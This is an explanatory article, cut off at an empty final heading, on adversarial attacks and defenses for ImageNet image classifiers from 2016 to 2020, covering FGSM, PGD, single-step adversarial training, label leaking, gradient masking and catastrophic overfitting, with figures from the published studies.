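# Early ImageNet defenses against adversarial examples, 2016 to 2019: from single-step adversarial training to feature denoising

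## Adversarial examples, attacks and how robustness is measured on ImageNet

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In image recognition, the change is often too faint for a person to notice. For example, a neural network may correctly label a photograph of a washing machine but mislabel the altered copy. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in neural networks in 2013, and other researchers soon began to look for defenses, at first on small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. From 2016 they also tried to protect classifiers for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Progress was hard to judge, and Carlini, Athalye and colleagues wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that most proposed defenses soon turned out to rest on incorrect or incomplete tests.

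### ImageNet and its classifiers

ImageNet holds more than 14 million photographs that people have labeled with nouns. Research papers mostly use a fixed subset from a yearly recognition contest that began in 2010. From 2012, that subset had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Many of the classes are similar, including 120 breeds of dog.

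Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's most likely class matches the label. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if the label is among the five most likely classes, so a network that confuses two similar terriers can still be counted as correct. The winning top-5 error in the contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A trained person's error rate on the same task is about 5%.

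Work on defenses repeatedly uses two families of network, Inception and ResNet. Inception networks, from Google, run filters of several sizes side by side at each stage. ResNets, which won the ImageNet competition in 2015, have shortcut connections that carry a layer's input past the layer, which lets designers stack many more layers. Inception-ResNet combines the two designs. The standard test network in 2016 was Inception v3. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) introduced it with a top-1 error of 21.2% and a top-5 error of 5.6%. It takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, with three color values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers per image.

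### The perturbation budget

An attacker who could change an image without limit could replace it with a picture of something else. Researchers therefore set a perturbation budget, ε, which is the most that any pixel value may change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so under a budget of 16/255 a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 84 to 116, a shift of up to about 6% of the brightness range in either direction. The limit applies to each color value separately, and the attacker may change all of them by the full amount.

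Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, limited the perturbation to at most 16/255 per pixel in most of their experiments, because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, made Inception v3 misclassify images with a much smaller budget of 1/255, changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

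A limit on how much each pixel can change only roughly approximates what people notice, and real attackers don't have to stay within it. Carlini and colleagues still defend it because it gives researchers a well-defined quantity to measure, and because a classifier that fails within the limit will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

### Attacks of one step and of many

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, written L(θ, x, y), where θ is the weights, x the image and y its true class. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class, so a confident mistake produces a large loss. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights to decide how to adjust them. An attacker can keep the weights fixed and use the gradient with respect to the pixels to change the image in a way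 that raises the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel value moves by the full budget, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. Take three pixel values, a budget of 16, and some invented gradients:

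| Pixel value | Gradient of the loss | Sign | After the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | +0.030 | + | 136 |
| 200 | −0.002 | − | 184 |
| 250 | +0.010 | + | 255 (266, cut off at the top of the scale) |

The second pixel moves as far as the first, although its gradient is fifteen times smaller, because only the gradient's sign matters. If the loss were linear over this range, it would rise by 16 × 0.030 + 16 × 0.002 + 5 × 0.010, or about 0.56. Random noise of the same size would on average leave the loss unchanged, because the increases and decreases would cancel.

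That difference is central to Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of adversarial examples. Networks behave almost linearly over short distances, and in a linear model many tiny changes that all push the same way add up. If the average gradient over the 268,203 inputs of Inception v3 were one millionth, the linear estimate of the rise in loss would be 268,203 × 16 × 0.000001, or about 4.3. That rise would cut the probability of the true class by a factor of about 73, for example from 90% to just over 1%.

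A variant moves the image toward a chosen wrong class instead of away from the right one. In Step-LL, short for "step least likely", the attacker picks the class to which the network gives the lowest probability, y_LL, and lowers the loss for that class, hence the minus sign:

$$x^{adv} = x - \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{LL})\big)$$

Many ImageNet classes are similar, so an attack that only pushes an image away from its true class may just turn one breed of sled dog into another. The least likely class for a dog is usually something very different, such as an airplane.

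FGSM and Step-LL are single-step attacks: they compute one gradient and trust it over the whole budget. The basic iterative method, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced, takes small steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each:

$$x^{0} = x, \qquad x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\big\}$$

The Clip operation moves any value outside the budget or the 0 to 255 range to the nearest permitted value. The attack ran for 20 steps with α = 1 and a budget of 16. Replacing the true class with the least likely one, and the plus sign with a minus, gives the iterative least-likely method.

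Projected gradient descent, or PGD, uses the same update from a different starting point. The attacker first adds random noise u to the image, within the budget, and climbs from there:

$$x^{0} = x + u, \qquad u_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$$

The "projection" in projected gradient descent is the clipping. A random start helps when the gradient at the original image is misleading, and the attacker can repeat the attack from many starts and keep the worst result for the model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) points out that the name is a little unfortunate, since it also refers to a general optimization method and the basic iterative method projects in the same way.

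The extra steps make the attack much stronger. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an Inception v3 network with ordinary training, whose top-1 accuracy on clean images was about 78%. The network still classified 29.5% of the images correctly under Step-LL at 16/255, but only 0.7% under the iterative least-likely method with the same budget.

### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

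The most direct defense is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples against the current network, updates the weights so that the network classifies them correctly, and repeats with new examples throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM in 2014 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and the network's error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim as a single objective:

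$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the change δ to an image x, with no entry larger than ε, that makes the loss as high as possible. The expectation averages this worst loss over the images and labels in the data 𝒟, and training adjusts the weights to make that average as low as possible. If the worst loss for an image is small, no permitted change can make its loss large, even one found by an attack invented later.

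No one can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so every attack only approximates it. Training against an attack that approximates it poorly can produce a network that resists only that attack. FGSM treats the loss as linear and takes a single step to the edge of the perturbation budget, while PGD takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. To test PGD, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better. Their evidence covers only the small networks they tried, and it does not rule out rare points with much higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

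Their MNIST network, trained with PGD, had 89.3% accuracy against the strongest white-box attack they tried, at a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 (about 76/255). On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, their PGD-trained network had 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% against the strongest white-box attack they tried at 8/255.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole defended model, including its weights and any image preprocessing, and can compute gradients through all of it. Carlini and colleagues treat this as the proper test because, as cryptographers have long held, a defender should assume that the enemy knows the design. A model that resists every white-box attacker also resists every attacker who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

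A transfer attack needs no access to the target model. The attacker computes adversarial examples on other models, and these often fool the target too. How well they transfer depends on both the attack and the models. In their 2016 work on adversarial training at scale, Kurakin and colleagues took images that fooled one Inception v3 network at 16/255 and tested them on a second one trained from different random starting weights. The second network misclassified 56% of the FGSM images, 46% of those from the basic iterative method and only 13% of those from the iterative least-likely method. The attack that was most effective against the first network transferred worst, perhaps because many steps fit the image too closely to that network. A defense may therefore look strong against transferred images because the attacker chose a method that transfers poorly.

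In a query attack, the attacker cannot see inside the target model but can submit images and read its outputs. If the outputs include probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to an image and measuring how the probabilities change. If the model returns only the winning class, the attacker can still search along the boundary between two classes. These attacks require many queries, and according to Carlini and colleagues, more than 100,000 is not unusual.

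An attacker who knows about a particular defense can design an attack against it, called an adaptive attack. Some researchers argue that defenses should be judged by adaptive attacks, because the standard attacks were tuned on earlier models and may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to its robustness.

### What the attacker wants

A targeted attack aims at one chosen wrong class, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Hitting a target is harder, so a successful targeted attack is more impressive. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used random targets on ImageNet for this reason, and added that classifying a German shepherd as a Doberman may not be a meaningful error.

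For a defense, resisting untargeted attacks is a stronger result than resisting targeted ones. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack succeeds if the network predicts any of the 999 wrong classes, while an attack with a randomly drawn target must produce that particular class. A network can resist every attempt to make it classify a husky as an airplane and still be easily made to classify it as a malamute. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) explains that robustness to targeted attacks alone is therefore a weaker claim. Some ImageNet defenses nonetheless reported only targeted results. The usual justification was that an untargeted attack may only confuse similar classes, such as two dog breeds, which is a good reason to use targeted attacks when evaluating an attack method but a poor one when evaluating a defense.

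For a targeted attack, the success rate is the share of images that the network assigns to the target class, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly. The two can add up to less than 100%, because the network may assign an image to a wrong class other than the target.

### Robust accuracy and gradient masking

A robust accuracy means little without the attack and the budget used to measure it. It is also only an upper bound, since a network that keeps 70% accuracy under one attack has at most 70% against the best possible attacker, and may have zero. When a test includes several attacks, the result also depends on whether the score is the average accuracy across them, the accuracy under the most damaging one, or the share of images classified correctly under every attack.

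The bound is especially loose under gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist close to the original images. Rounding pixel values inside the model can cause masking because it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere. Single-step adversarial training can cause it unintentionally. Masking leaves the boundaries between classes roughly where they were, so adversarial images computed on another model still cause errors.

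Athalye and colleagues list signs that a defense's gradients are unreliable. Extra steps or full knowledge of the model should never make an attack weaker, so the gradients are probably at fault if FGSM beats an iterative attack or a transfer attack beats a white-box one. They are also suspect if random guessing within the perturbation budget finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed, or if an attack with an unlimited budget fails to reach 100% success. Passing these checks does not prove a defense sound, but failing one is good reason to distrust its reported robustness.

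### Why ImageNet was hard in 2016

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and an image for Inception v3 has 87 times as many. If the model is treated as approximately linear, the harm an attacker can do with a fixed perturbation budget grows with the number of values. ImageNet also has a thousand classes, many of them similar, so almost every photograph is close to some wrong class.

In adversarial training, each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training update. Training on single-step examples therefore roughly doubles the computation for every image attacked. Seven steps, the number Mądry and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, multiply it by about eight, and twenty steps by about twenty-one. Robust networks also seem to need more capacity. When Mądry's group trained small networks against PGD, the networks ended up assigning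 the same class to every image.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio ran their ImageNet experiments on 50 machines at once. In their main experiments, they trained on single-step examples. They also tried training on iterative examples but reported no benefit. This required a lot of computation, the network did not become robust, and its accuracy on clean images dropped significantly. They suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

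## Single-step adversarial training of Inception v3 in 2016

Until late 2016, researchers had tried adversarial training only on small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues used it to train Inception v3 on ImageNet, with Step-LL as the main training attack. The trained network resisted single-step attacks almost completely but had almost no resistance to the strongest iterative attack.

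### The training recipe

A network learns from small batches of images and updates its weights after each one. Here each machine worked on 32 images at a time. It replaced 16 of them with Step-LL examples, computed from those images using the network's current weights, and left the other 16 clean. The network then took one training step on the mixed batch.

The loss gave the two halves of the batch different weights:

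$$\text{Loss} = \frac{1}{(m-k)+\lambda k}\left(\sum_{i \in \text{clean}} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda \sum_{i \in \text{adv}} L(\theta, x_i^{adv}, y_i)\right)$$

Here m is the batch size (32), k is the number of adversarial images (16), and λ is the weight of an adversarial image relative to a clean one (0.3). The divisor is 16 + 0.3 × 16 = 20.8, and the adversarial images contribute 4.8 of that. They made up half the batch but had only about 23% of the weight in the loss.

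Training on more adversarial images per batch made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. With 4 per batch, it reached 65.8% accuracy under Step-LL at 16/255 and kept its full clean accuracy of about 78%. With 16, it reached 75.4% under the same attack but lost 0.6 points on clean images. Filling the whole batch with adversarial images raised accuracy under attack by only another 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 1.3.

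Networks trained with a single fixed perturbation budget ε became robust only to that budget, so Kurakin and colleagues drew a new ε for each adversarial example. They took the absolute value of a sample from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8/255, cut off at 16/255. Small budgets were therefore the most common, and about half were below 5/255.

The recipe also relied on batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch. Kurakin and colleagues found it important to put clean and adversarial images in the same batch. However, Xie and Yuille later found in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) that this mixing weakened networks trained against PGD.

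The 50 machines trained synchronously, so each update used 1,600 images. Accuracy peaked after roughly 130,000 to 150,000 updates (150,000 is about 187 passes through the training set). The first 10,000 updates used only clean images, mainly so that many experiments could share one starting point. Waiting longer to add adversarial examples, up to 40,000 updates, lowered accuracy under large perturbations by as much as 4 points.

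Kurakin and colleagues chose Step-LL after comparing several single-step training methods in shorter runs, testing the networks mostly with FGSM. At 16/255, a network without adversarial training had 36.7% accuracy. Training on Step-LL raised this to 72.2%, and a variant with a random target class did equally well. Training on random noise did not help. A version of FGSM that used the network's predicted class instead of the true one reached only 40.0%. Ordinary FGSM gave the highest accuracy, 83.2%, but Kurakin and colleagues considered this inflated by an effect they called label leaking.

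### Accuracy under one step and under many

The table gives the top-1 accuracy that Kurakin and colleagues measured for ordinary and adversarially trained Inception v3 networks on the 50,000 validation images. Perturbation budgets are on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

| Attack | Training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-LL | Ordinary | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
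| Step-LL | Adversarial | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterative least-likely | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| Iterative least-likely | Adversarial | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Basic iterative | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Basic iterative | Adversarial | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |

The defense looked almost completely effective against Step-LL. At a perturbation size of 16/255, it raised top-1 accuracy from 29.5% to 73.9%, within four points of the accuracy on clean images, and top-5 accuracy from 57.2% to 91.4%. It lowered top-1 accuracy on clean images by 0.8 points.

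Single-step adversarial training made almost no difference against the iterative least-likely method. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, the trained network classified 1.5% of the images correctly, compared with 0.7% for the undefended one. At 2/255, the iterative attack takes only two or three steps, yet it cut the trained network's accuracy to 29.1%, while one Step-LL step left it at 73.5%. Under the basic iterative method, the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one at every budget.

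The network's accuracy under Step-LL rose from 73.5% to 74.5% as the attack's budget grew from 2 to 8. An attacker with a budget of 8 can make any change that a budget of 2 allows, so accuracy under the best possible attack can never rise with the budget. Step-LL must therefore have missed harmful changes that its budget allowed. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues later found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) that this network masks its gradients.

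Kurakin and colleagues reported the failure but still recommended adversarial training wherever security was a concern, because they considered it the most secure of the known defenses. Their results support that recommendation only for single-step attacks.

They also tried changing the network's activation function, the rule each unit applies to its input. The usual rule, ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. One replacement, which shrinks large values, raised accuracy under the iterative least-likely method from 8.0% to 25.8% at 4/255. At 16/255 accuracy rose only from 1.6% to 2.4%, and the network lost about 2 points of accuracy on clean images and 10 under Step-LL.

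### Label leaking

When Kurakin and colleagues trained and tested a network with FGSM, it was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. Its accuracy was 76.6% on clean images and 87.0% on FGSM examples at 16/255. A comparable network trained and tested with Step-LL had an accuracy of 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% on Step-LL examples.

They define an image's label as leaked if the network correctly classifies the adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies one made without it. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label in a simple, predictable way. If the network learns to recognize the patterns that go with each class, the perturbation gives it a clue to the right answer. The effect disappeared with attacks that did not use the true label. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to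 recognize.

Label leaking had gone unnoticed on smaller problems. Kurakin and colleagues re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow's group had trained with FGSM in 2014 and found label leaking there too, but on at most 79 of 10,000 test images. The attack caused far more errors than the leaks prevented, so accuracy under attack stayed below clean accuracy for most perturbation sizes.

They therefore advised against testing robustness with FGSM or any other single-step attack that uses the true label. Testers can instead use Step-LL, or run FGSM with the network's top predicted class in place of the true label. Otherwise, a comparison of the two networks above would favor the FGSM-trained one by 15 points, largely because the perturbations in its test revealed the true labels.

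Later experiments on CIFAR-10 tested the explanation more directly. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) studied networks after catastrophic overfitting, a sudden change during single-step training in which accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to zero while accuracy under FGSM climbs. They gave each image a random label, computed the FGSM perturbation as if that label were true, and checked whether the network predicted it. A normal network would do so less than 10% of the time, but a network trained at 16/255 did so more than 90% of the time, so its predictions depended mainly on the perturbation rather than the image. In another network, trained at 8/255, removing one channel from the first layer cut FGSM accuracy from 99.3% to 13.0% and hardly changed accuracy on clean images.

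*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these perturbations to backdoor triggers, which are patterns that someone plants in training data to make a network give a chosen answer whenever they appear in an input. According to the paper, the single-step perturbations for each class share a component that the network learns to recognize.

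Other evidence complicates the original explanation. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with Step-LL examples, which are made without the true label. The network still had 95.2% accuracy on FGSM examples at 16/255, against 92.3% on clean images. It could not have learned to recognize FGSM patterns from FGSM examples, because it saw none in training. Na and colleagues suggest that single-step training bends the loss surface so that, a short way along the FGSM direction, the gradient turns slightly backward and moving further lowers the loss. Their test did use the true label, however, so the advice about testing holds under either explanation.

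### Larger networks and iterative training examples

Kurakin and colleagues also tested whether larger networks benefit more from adversarial training. They first added two Inception blocks to the network. With adversarial training, this deeper version had 78.1% accuracy on clean images and 74.4% under Step-LL at 16/255, slightly better than the standard network on both.

They then varied only the width, multiplying the number of filters in every layer by a factor between 0.5 and 2. Doubling the filters roughly quadruples the number of weights, since each layer has twice as many inputs and twice as many outputs. Wider networks were also more accurate on clean images, so they measured robustness as accuracy under attack divided by clean accuracy.

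Without adversarial training, this ratio was highest at an intermediate width. With adversarial training, it kept rising as the network grew wider. The extra width helped most against single-step attacks, which the network already resisted, and the ratio for these attacks came close to 1 at double width. Wider networks also tended to do better against iterative attacks, with some exceptions, but none had a ratio near 1.

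Kurakin and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, training on iterative examples, but it failed. They reported no figures for these runs, so it is hard to tell how close they came to succeeding.

Their suggestion that much larger networks might be necessary was one possible explanation of the 2016 result. The following year, Mądry's group succeeded with PGD on smaller images, which shows that multi-step training can work. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) note in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* that the 2016 attempt lacked PGD's random start. The 2016 project and that of Mądry's group also differed in dataset, network and budget, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered.

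### The argument from poor transfer

Kurakin and colleagues also studied what an attacker could do without access to the network's weights. They tested the two Inception v3 networks whose transfer rates are given in the previous section, an Inception v3 with a different activation function, and the newer Inception v4.

At a perturbation size of 16/255, FGSM examples transferred most often between every pair of models, at rates of 47% to 59%, followed by those from the basic iterative method at 30% to 46% and the iterative least-likely method at 9% to 15%.

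They also measured the error rate when the attacker sends every altered image without checking it on the first network. When the images were made on one standard Inception v3 network and sent to another, the second misclassified 52% of the FGSM images and 32% of the iterative least-likely ones. A standard Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images, so the iterative attack, which cut accuracy to nearly zero on the first network, added only about ten percentage points of error on the second.

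They concluded from these results that adversarial training should give what they called indirect robustness against attackers without access to the network. Such attackers have to rely on images made to fool a different network. The trained network resists the single-step attacks, which transfer well between networks, and the iterative attacks that defeat it transfer poorly.

The argument was reasonable but had gaps. The low transfer rates came from two iterative methods, and another might transfer better. If the adversarial examples transferred poorly because they fit one network too closely, an attacker could try to avoid that. Transfer also improved with a larger perturbation budget. Between 8/255 and 16/255, the number of images that fooled the second network grew by more than 20%, while the number that fooled the first grew by less than 1%.

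The claim about single-step attacks was weaker still, because it rested on tests in which the attacker used the adversarially trained network's own gradients. Those gradients normally give the most damaging single step, so a network that resists that step should also resist one computed on another network, but only if the gradients are informative. All four networks in the transfer experiments had ordinary training, and Kurakin and colleagues did not report how well the adversarially trained network classified adversarial images computed on any of them.

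## Why single-step training gave false robustness

In 2017 Tramèr and colleagues attacked the 2016 network with adversarial images computed on other models. They used Step-LL on 10,000 test images, with a budget of about 16/255. The network misclassified 26.6% of the images when the attacker used the network's own gradients, but 36.3% when the attacker used gradients from an ordinary Inception v4. Its error on clean images was 22.0%, so the attacker without access to the network added about three times as much error as the one who knew its weights.

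Adversarial training did provide some robustness, since the same images generated using Inception v4 caused 43.8% error on an ordinary Inception v3, 7.5 points more than on the adversarially trained model. In the white-box test, adversarial training had appeared to reduce error by 43 points, from 69.6% to 26.6%.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

Adversarial training aims for a low loss under the worst permitted change to each image. Single-step training replaces that worst change with the result of one gradient step:

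$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x^{adv}_{\theta},\; y\big)\Big]$$

The adversarial example carries the subscript θ because FGSM computes it from the network's own gradient. The weights θ therefore do two jobs. They determine how well the network classifies the adversarial example, and they also determine which example the attack produces. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the network robust, or by bending the loss surface so that the attack misses the harmful changes. In a robust network, the attack comes close to the worst case, and the worst case is mild:

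$$L(\theta, x^{adv}_{\theta}, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0$$

Tramèr and colleagues call the alternative a degenerate minimum. Here the attack finds only mild changes, although much worse ones exist within the budget:

$$L(\theta, x^{adv}_{\theta}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Both solutions can give the same low training loss, so the objective does not favor the robust one. Tramèr and colleagues compare the degenerate minimum to reward hacking, in which a system meets its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

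An invented image with a single pixel value shows how this can happen. Let δ be the change to that value, and let the loss be

$$L(\delta)=\begin{cases}0.2\,(-\delta-1) & \text{if } \delta<-1\\ 0.1+0.1\,\delta & \text{if } -1\le\delta\le 1\\ 0.2 & \text{if } \delta>1\end{cases}$$

On the clean image the loss is 0.1, so the network gives the true class a probability of about 90%. The slope there is positive, so FGSM with a budget of 16 moves to δ = +16. The surface flattens at +1, so the attack ends at a loss of 0.2, or a probability of 82%, rather than the loss of 1.7 that a constant slope would give. In the other direction the loss falls to zero at −1 and then climbs to 3.0 at −16, where the true class has a probability of 5%. FGSM training never produces the example at −16, so it doesn't correct the error there.

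Now suppose the attacker takes a random step of 8 before computing the gradient. If the random step goes to −8, the slope there is −0.2, and a second step of 8 reaches −16, where the loss is 3.0. If it goes to +8, the surface is flat and the loss stays at 0.2. This attacker therefore succeeds half the time, while FGSM always fails.

### Measurements on the 2016 network

To test whether the real network had this kind of loss surface, Tramèr and colleagues took 1,000 images and compared the loss after Step-LL with the highest loss an iterative attack could find. On average, Step-LL reached 19% of that loss in an ordinary Inception v3 and 7% in the adversarially trained one. For an Inception-ResNet, the ratio fell from 17% to 8%. The iterative attack may have missed the maximum, so the true ratios could be lower.

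The single-step and iterative attacks also pointed in less similar directions. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average gradient was longer in the trained network than in the ordinary one (0.17 against 0.10), so the loss surface around each image was curved rather than flat. A very flat surface could also have made the gradient uninformative, but would have been less worrying.

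Adversarial training weakened the Step-LL attack when its images were computed on the trained network. Images computed on the adversarially trained Inception v3 caused 31.1% error on Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for images computed on an ordinary Inception v3. If the trained network had only memorized the patterns of its training attack, images computed on it should have fooled other networks as often as before.

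### A random step before the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues turned the idea of a random first step into an attack called R+FGSM:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0},\mathbf{I})\big), \qquad x^{adv} = x' + (\varepsilon-\alpha)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x'} L(\theta, x', y)\big)$$

Here 𝒩(0, I) is random noise drawn separately for each pixel value, and only its sign matters. With α set to half the budget, as in their ImageNet tests, each value moves 8 up or down at random and then 8 in the direction of the gradient's sign. It ends up 16 higher, 16 lower or back where it started. The attack still computes only one gradient. R+Step-LL does the same, but its gradient step moves toward the least likely class.

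The table gives top-1 error rates, so higher numbers mean a more damaging attack. The two-step attack is an iterative least-likely attack with steps of 8.

| Network | Training | Clean | Step-LL | Step-LL from Inception v4 | R+Step-LL | Two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Ordinary | 22.0% | 69.6% | 43.8% | 80.0% | 86.3% |
| Inception v3 | Adversarial | 22.0% | 26.6% | 36.3% | 64.8% | 58.3% |
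| Inception-ResNet v2 | Ordinary | 19.6% | 50.7% | 38.0% | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | Adversarial | 19.8% | 21.4% | 31.0% | 37.5% | 41.6% |

The random step raised the error of the 2016 network from 26.6% to 64.8%. It did more damage than the two-step attack, which uses a gradient for both steps. Near the original images, following this network's gradient was less effective than moving in a random direction. The problem was milder in the Inception-ResNet, where two gradient steps still worked slightly better than a random step followed by a gradient step.

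R+Step-LL images transferred less well between networks, so the attack mainly threatened defenders whose weights were known. The 2016 argument that defenders were safe from attackers who didn't know the weights also assumed that iterative attacks transfer poorly, but Na and colleagues found an exception on CIFAR-10. At a perturbation size of 16/255, a network with single-step training kept 55.8% accuracy on images made by an iterative attack on an ordinary network, but only 28.5% when the images came from another network with single-step training. An attacker who copies the defender's training method can therefore do much better than one who uses an ordinary network.

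Tramèr and colleagues tried training an MNIST network on R+FGSM examples. It reached over 90% accuracy on R+FGSM images but only 18.0% under 20 steps of PGD. They then used examples computed on other, fixed networks instead, whose strength the network being trained cannot influence.

### The return of single-step training in 2020

Three years later, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that a different random start could make single-step training work. Their method draws each pixel's starting change u uniformly from the whole budget, takes one long step and clips the result:

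$$\delta = \mathrm{Clip}_{\varepsilon}\big\{u + 1.25\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+u, y)\big)\big\}, \qquad u_i \sim \mathrm{Uniform}[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$$

R+FGSM always starts at plus or minus half the budget and takes a shorter step. To see which difference mattered, Wong and colleagues trained MNIST networks ten times with each combination. Training on R+FGSM averaged 34.6% accuracy under PGD, with a standard deviation of 36 points, because some runs worked and others failed. The uniform start raised the average to 72.9%. Also making the step equal to the full budget raised it to 86.2%, with a standard deviation of less than one point.

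High accuracy under PGD could still have come from gradient masking, so Wong and colleagues tested small MNIST networks with an exact solver, which proves for each image whether any permitted change can fool the network. At a budget of 0.1 on the 0 to 1 scale, the solver verified that 96.8% of images were robust with single-step training and 96.7% with PGD training. The solver doesn't rely on gradients, so the robustness at that budget was genuine.

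On ImageNet, they trained a ResNet-50 in about 12 hours on four graphics cards and tested it with 50 steps of untargeted PGD from ten random starts. With perturbations limited to 2/255 in both training and testing, the model had 60.9% accuracy on clean images and 43.4% under attack. At 4/255, the figures were 55.5% and 30.2%. "Free" adversarial training, an earlier shortcut that uses each gradient to update both the image and the weights, reached 43.3% under attack at 2/255 and 31.1% at 4/255, but took 52 hours.

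### Catastrophic overfitting

The recipe was sensitive to the random start and the step size. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Wong and colleagues got 46.1% robust accuracy with a random start and a step of 10/255. Without the random start, or with a step of 16/255, they got 0%. In the failed runs, robust accuracy collapsed suddenly, which they named catastrophic overfitting. They could detect the collapse by running five-step PGD on one training batch after each epoch (a pass through the training data). Stopping the run without a random start just before the collapse kept robust accuracy at 38.9%, but reduced clean accuracy from 85.2% to 71.1%.

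Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that the random start only raises the perturbation budget at which training fails. On CIFAR-10, the largest workable budget rose from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. They also trained a network with plain FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had been no more than 5% above the loss under FGSM, so a single step had approximated PGD well for most of the run.

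They measured the change with gradient alignment, the cosine similarity between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the perturbation budget. It fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch. FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly when the gradient is constant across the budget, and after the collapse the gradients at nearby points were almost perpendicular. Networks with random initial weights tend to have well-aligned gradients, which helps explain why single-step training usually starts well.

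The same collapse occurred in a tiny network with one layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, however, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

### GradAlign and N-FGSM

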